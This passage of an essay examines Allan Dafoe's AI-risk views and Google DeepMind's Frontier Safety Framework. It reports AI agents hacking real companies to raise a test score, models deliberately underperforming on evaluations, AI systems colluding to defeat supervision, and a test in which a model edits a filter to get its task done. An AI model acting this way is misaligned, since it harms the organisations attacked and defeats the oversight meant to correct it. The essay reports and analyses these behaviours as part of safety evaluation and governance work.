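Campaigners now cite the statement mainly as proof that experts are worried, often in support of much stronger claims. In a text that a blog reposted as *The problem with advanced AI* (2025), the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes the statement as widely endorsed by senior researchers, then argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Many signatories would not accept that. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of ControlAI, a group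 that wants to prohibit superintelligence, opens with the claim that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". Newspapers interpreted the statement the same way in 2023, but it doesn't contain that claim.

Events have weakened the objection that the danger is too remote to matter. In 2023 Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would need an unpredictable scientific advance. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and leading AI pioneers backed the warning (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Days later Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

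ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story, discussed these warnings alongside disclosures that July by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had hacked into other organisations. Ng's question is still open. On how reasonable it is to fear a cataclysm, the Associated Press wrote, "No one knows." Its report divides doomsday scenarios into AI that takes control and AI in the hands of rogue states or criminals. The structural risks that Dafoe had written about don't clearly fit either category.

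A similar objection about publicity has since come from CAIS itself. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, CAIS published the *MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories accuse Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public while it races to build AI that improves itself. CAIS also says that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Amodei had been among the first names on the 2023 list, and CAIS's complaint about him was much the same as the one Kantrowitz had made about the executives CAIS recruited. Tegmark, the law professor Laurence Tribe and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed both statements. They evidently saw no contradiction in sharing Amodei's stated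 fear of extinction and distrusting how his company uses it.

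## What Dafoe has done and argued since signing

Dafoe signed a warning about extinction from AI while working for a company that builds advanced AI, and he went on working there. The obvious objection is that people who fear this outcome from AI should stop building it. Lazar and colleagues raised it against chief executives in 2023, but it applies to employees too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, opposes working at AI companies "except in some safety roles", according to 80,000 Hours' *Bonus*, a compilation of podcast interviews. Dafoe's job is probably one of the exceptions, although he points out that an unsafe AI assistant is a bad product, so safety work also helps a company's sales.

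Dafoe spoke at length in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. He recorded it in 2024, and it came out on 14 February 2025. He was by then Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. His small team tests the company's most capable models for dangerous abilities, advises on regulation and policy, and tries to anticipate what will happen on the way to AGI.

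### Why one company's restraint may not last

Dafoe's argument goes back to his doctoral work on whether anyone controls technological change. Many historians of technology think that people do, because when they study an invention closely they find individuals making choices. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that these historians miss the pressure under which people choose. Technology only opens the door, he said, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, a group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, and must then adopt it too or lose resources to that rival.

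His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, they gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them not to make any, until the country had lost the skill. Japan kept this up for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to come back with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

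Although the example shows how restraint can end, the restraint lasted two centuries, and most people who want a pause in AI would settle for far less. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan from invasion. AI companies have much less protection. Dafoe cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, which cuts the cost of training a given model about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. If one company declined to build it, many others could soon afford to.

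Dafoe thinks caution is still useful despite this. A two-year-old model is much worse than the best ones, so responsible developers could use the best models to defend against people who misuse older ones. He called this "the win condition". It depends on careful companies staying ahead, which gives them a reason to keep building. It also depends on defence being practical. Dafoe said a single bioweapon could do a lot of damage before anyone could distribute a vaccine, whereas software companies can often patch a flaw quickly.

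### Where he sees room to steer

Dafoe argues that some efforts to change a technology's course achieve little because the market would have produced the same result anyway. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Researchers worried about AGI developed it, but he suggested that without them companies might have found it a couple of years later, because they needed it for their products. He would rather see safety researchers work on problems that companies don't have to solve for today's products, such as a future system that hides its real goals from its developers. He compared this to inventing the seat belt before the car.

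His other proposal is to make AI better at helping people, states and other AI systems cooperate, and he helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation for this purpose. Dafoe argued that coordination would help even if engineers had only "90%" solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what its operators intend. If they knew that they couldn't trust their models beyond a certain point, a world able to coordinate could keep AI within that limit. If alignment were completely solved but the great powers were still rivals, each would have obedient AI systems working against the others' interests.

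Dafoe mostly discussed catastrophic risk this way in the interview, and he gave no probability of extinction. He said that the willingness of American and Soviet leaders to gamble with nuclear war had arguably done humanity more harm, in expectation, than the world wars. He also gave a new example of structural risk, one that nobody could have discovered by inspecting the technology itself. According to some historians, railways made war more likely by giving an advantage to whichever army mobilised first and by making mobilisation hard to stop.

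Dafoe acknowledged that cooperation has its own dangers. Developers often plan to use some AI systems to supervise others, which would fail if the systems colluded. AI systems might also leave people out because they cooperate much better with one another. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued for something like the opposite approach, in which AI becomes superhuman at subjects such as materials science but remains socially naive, and so easier to manage. Dafoe replied that rapid technological change would cause disruption that an uncoordinated world might not handle. He called his own view a bet and said researchers should keep testing it.

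### Does this justify building it?

Dafoe's point about competition is a good argument against Google stopping by itself, but a poor one against every company stopping together. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, as quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Such a prohibition would be very hard to agree on and enforce. But Dafoe believes that global coordination is almost enough for a good outcome, so he can't dismiss the idea merely because companies compete.

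Another objection is that Google DeepMind is itself competing to build advanced AI. Dafoe had written in 2018 that racing makes a disaster with misaligned AI much more likely, and a company that stays at the frontier adds to the pressure on its rivals. To justify taking part, he needs to show that the company's caution does more good than its speed does harm. His evidence was mainly the character of its leaders. He said that much depends on key individuals at pivotal moments in history, and he praised Hassabis and Legg for their wisdom and concern for safety. That praise may be fair, but they run the company that employs him, and outsiders can't easily check it. The argument also fits awkwardly with his view of history, because if individual leaders matter so much at such moments, a leader's decision to stop might matter too.

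Wiblin raised a complaint from the campaign group Pause AI that companies are exposing everyone to a possible disaster without asking them. Dafoe replied that people's concerns deserve to be taken seriously, and that public debate, regulators and government AI safety institutes already give society some say. He also pointed to benefits such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaFold is a weak example of what AGI would offer, because it is a narrow system that people who oppose AGI could keep. Dafoe answers these opponents by arguing that general systems will probably prevail anyway, since one model trained on everything tends to beat separate models for poetry, history and email.

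Wiblin also said that AI companies talk about wanting regulation but had not lobbied for any specific law that would really bind them. Dafoe cited Google's voluntary commitments to the White House and at two international summits, and its help in drafting the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. He said he had been impressed by how seriously Google took the White House commitments internally. But he didn't answer Wiblin's point, because he named no such law that Google had asked for.

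Events in 2026 have supported Dafoe's description of the problem. In June, Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies. Altman then said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. So a company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, but OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. That month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to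 keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Competition explains why people who believe this continue, but doesn't show that they are right to do so.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

A company that keeps building AI needs a way to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. In May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy for making that decision. Dragan and King had also signed the 2023 statement. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a policy.

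The policy works in roughly the same way for each kind of danger. The steps below are the ones for cyberattacks in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

1. Staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. They call this a critical capability level. A model reaches the one for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. To judge this, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains, staff studied several major attacks, estimated with experts what each step had cost, and asked how far AI could reduce that cost.
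2. They test each new frontier model before its first general release outside the company, and later versions if these are substantially more capable. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that an attacker might give it. They also set an alert threshold, meant to warn them before a model reaches the critical level.
3. If a model reaches the alert threshold, they investigate how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If they decide that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold.
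4. If a model reaches the critical level, they protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. They add safeguards such as monitoring and checks on users' identity. They then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before release.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has already triggered the third step. It reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

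Under the policy, Google DeepMind may count it in a model's favour that a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because another release then adds less danger. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is the kind of structural risk Dafoe had described.

The safeguards in the fourth step are conditions for release, while further development requires only adequate security for the weights. The 2023 paper on model evaluation, which Dafoe co-wrote, went further, proposing that worrying results should delay or pause training.

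### How the policy has changed

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concentrated on people misusing models. In February 2025, version 2 added recommended levels of security, safety cases and a first attempt to deal with AI that deliberately undermines human control. The company proposed to monitor models automatically for signs of this, but did not expect monitoring to be enough if models became much better at the reasoning needed to undermine control. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) names Dafoe as one of nine people who led the work. It also describes security as a collective-action problem, because one company's precautions are worth much less if the others don't take them.

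*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3 of the framework that September. The new version added a critical level for harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. The second change closed an important gap, because a model that could take over AI research might do harm before any customer used it.

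Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for less extreme risks. A model reaches one of these if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model reaches the highest level for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company writes that unrestricted access to such a model could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence against the systems it helped to build, a concern much closer to the 2023 statement than ordinary cybercrime is.

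Outsiders have criticised the policy from the beginning. In May 2024 a critic wrote in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it would be "quite disappointing" if nothing stronger followed for months. Version 2 came nearly nine months later. The outside analysis of version 3.1 is positive about the tracked levels and stronger security, but describes the new governance section as thin and the policy as still reliant on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability. This criticism is fair, because the section is one short paragraph and doesn't say who decides whether a risk is acceptable.

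Wiblin had made a similar complaint to Dafoe, who agreed that companies should not decide alone. Dafoe called the policy a "first best guess" at future rules and said governments and independent evaluators would have important roles. He didn't want each company to keep its own framework permanently.

Wiblin also worried that everything depends on the tests, which might miss a dangerous ability. Dafoe's answer was to release models in stages, first to staff, then to trusted testers and later to the public, and to keep the weights private so that a company can still add safeguards. Google did something similar in September 2026, when it initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's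 approach to the model.

### From toy tests to real break-ins

Much of the policy's early testing came from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues, including Dafoe. They tested Gemini 1.0 in four areas. For persuasion, they had people talk to the model and checked, for example, whether it could get them to click on a link. For self-proliferation, they gave it tasks it would need to complete to set up new copies of itself. They also tested hacking and "self-reasoning", a model's ability to understand its own situation and change it.

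Dafoe described two of the self-reasoning tests to 80,000 Hours. In one, the model had to write an email containing certain words, but a filter kept deleting them. The model could succeed if it noticed the problem, looked through its files and removed the words from the filter's list. In the other, the model had to answer questions about two historical events, only one of which had happened before its training data ended. It had one web search and needed to use it for the later event.

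Gemini 1.0 did poorly on most of these tests. On a five-point scale that Dafoe called "very subjective", it scored 3 for persuasion, 2 for self-proliferation, and between 1 and 2 for both hacking and self-reasoning. The team also asked professional forecasters when future models would do better. Dafoe stressed that a low score is reassuring only if the testers have found the best the model can do, which can take months of experimenting. He expected models to have quite significant hacking abilities within 6 to 18 months.

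These results are now only of historical interest. In the filter test, researchers built a simulated computer system to see whether a model would tamper with its surroundings to complete a task. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into real companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, a problem that hardly arose with Gemini 1.0. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as sections on independent testing.

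The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) rated Google DeepMind's public account of its biological and chemical tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and Anthropic's account for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed. In Axios's *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google DeepMind representative said the company had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants.

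### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' statement of 28 July 2026, addresses the problem Dafoe had described. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories argue that society may need an "option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They don't ask for a pause now. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reason that no company or country can slow AI down alone.

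The letter's signatories make Dafoe's argument about competition, but they use it to call for coordination rather than to explain why a company keeps developing AI. Their request fits in one sentence, although the full letter is longer. Mowshowitz reproduced and endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it too.

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures, 191 of them from Google, in a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day it came out. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer, wrote in a comment that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of working on capability evaluations. At least eight of the Google employees had also signed the 2023 statement: Rohin Shah, Victoria Krakovna, Mary Phuong, Tom Everitt, Zachary Kenton, Neel Nanda, Sebastian Farquhar and Anca Dragan.

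Neither Dafoe nor Hassabis is among the 867 people named in that copy. Dafoe's absence doesn't indicate his view, because another 267 people signed anonymously and the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).
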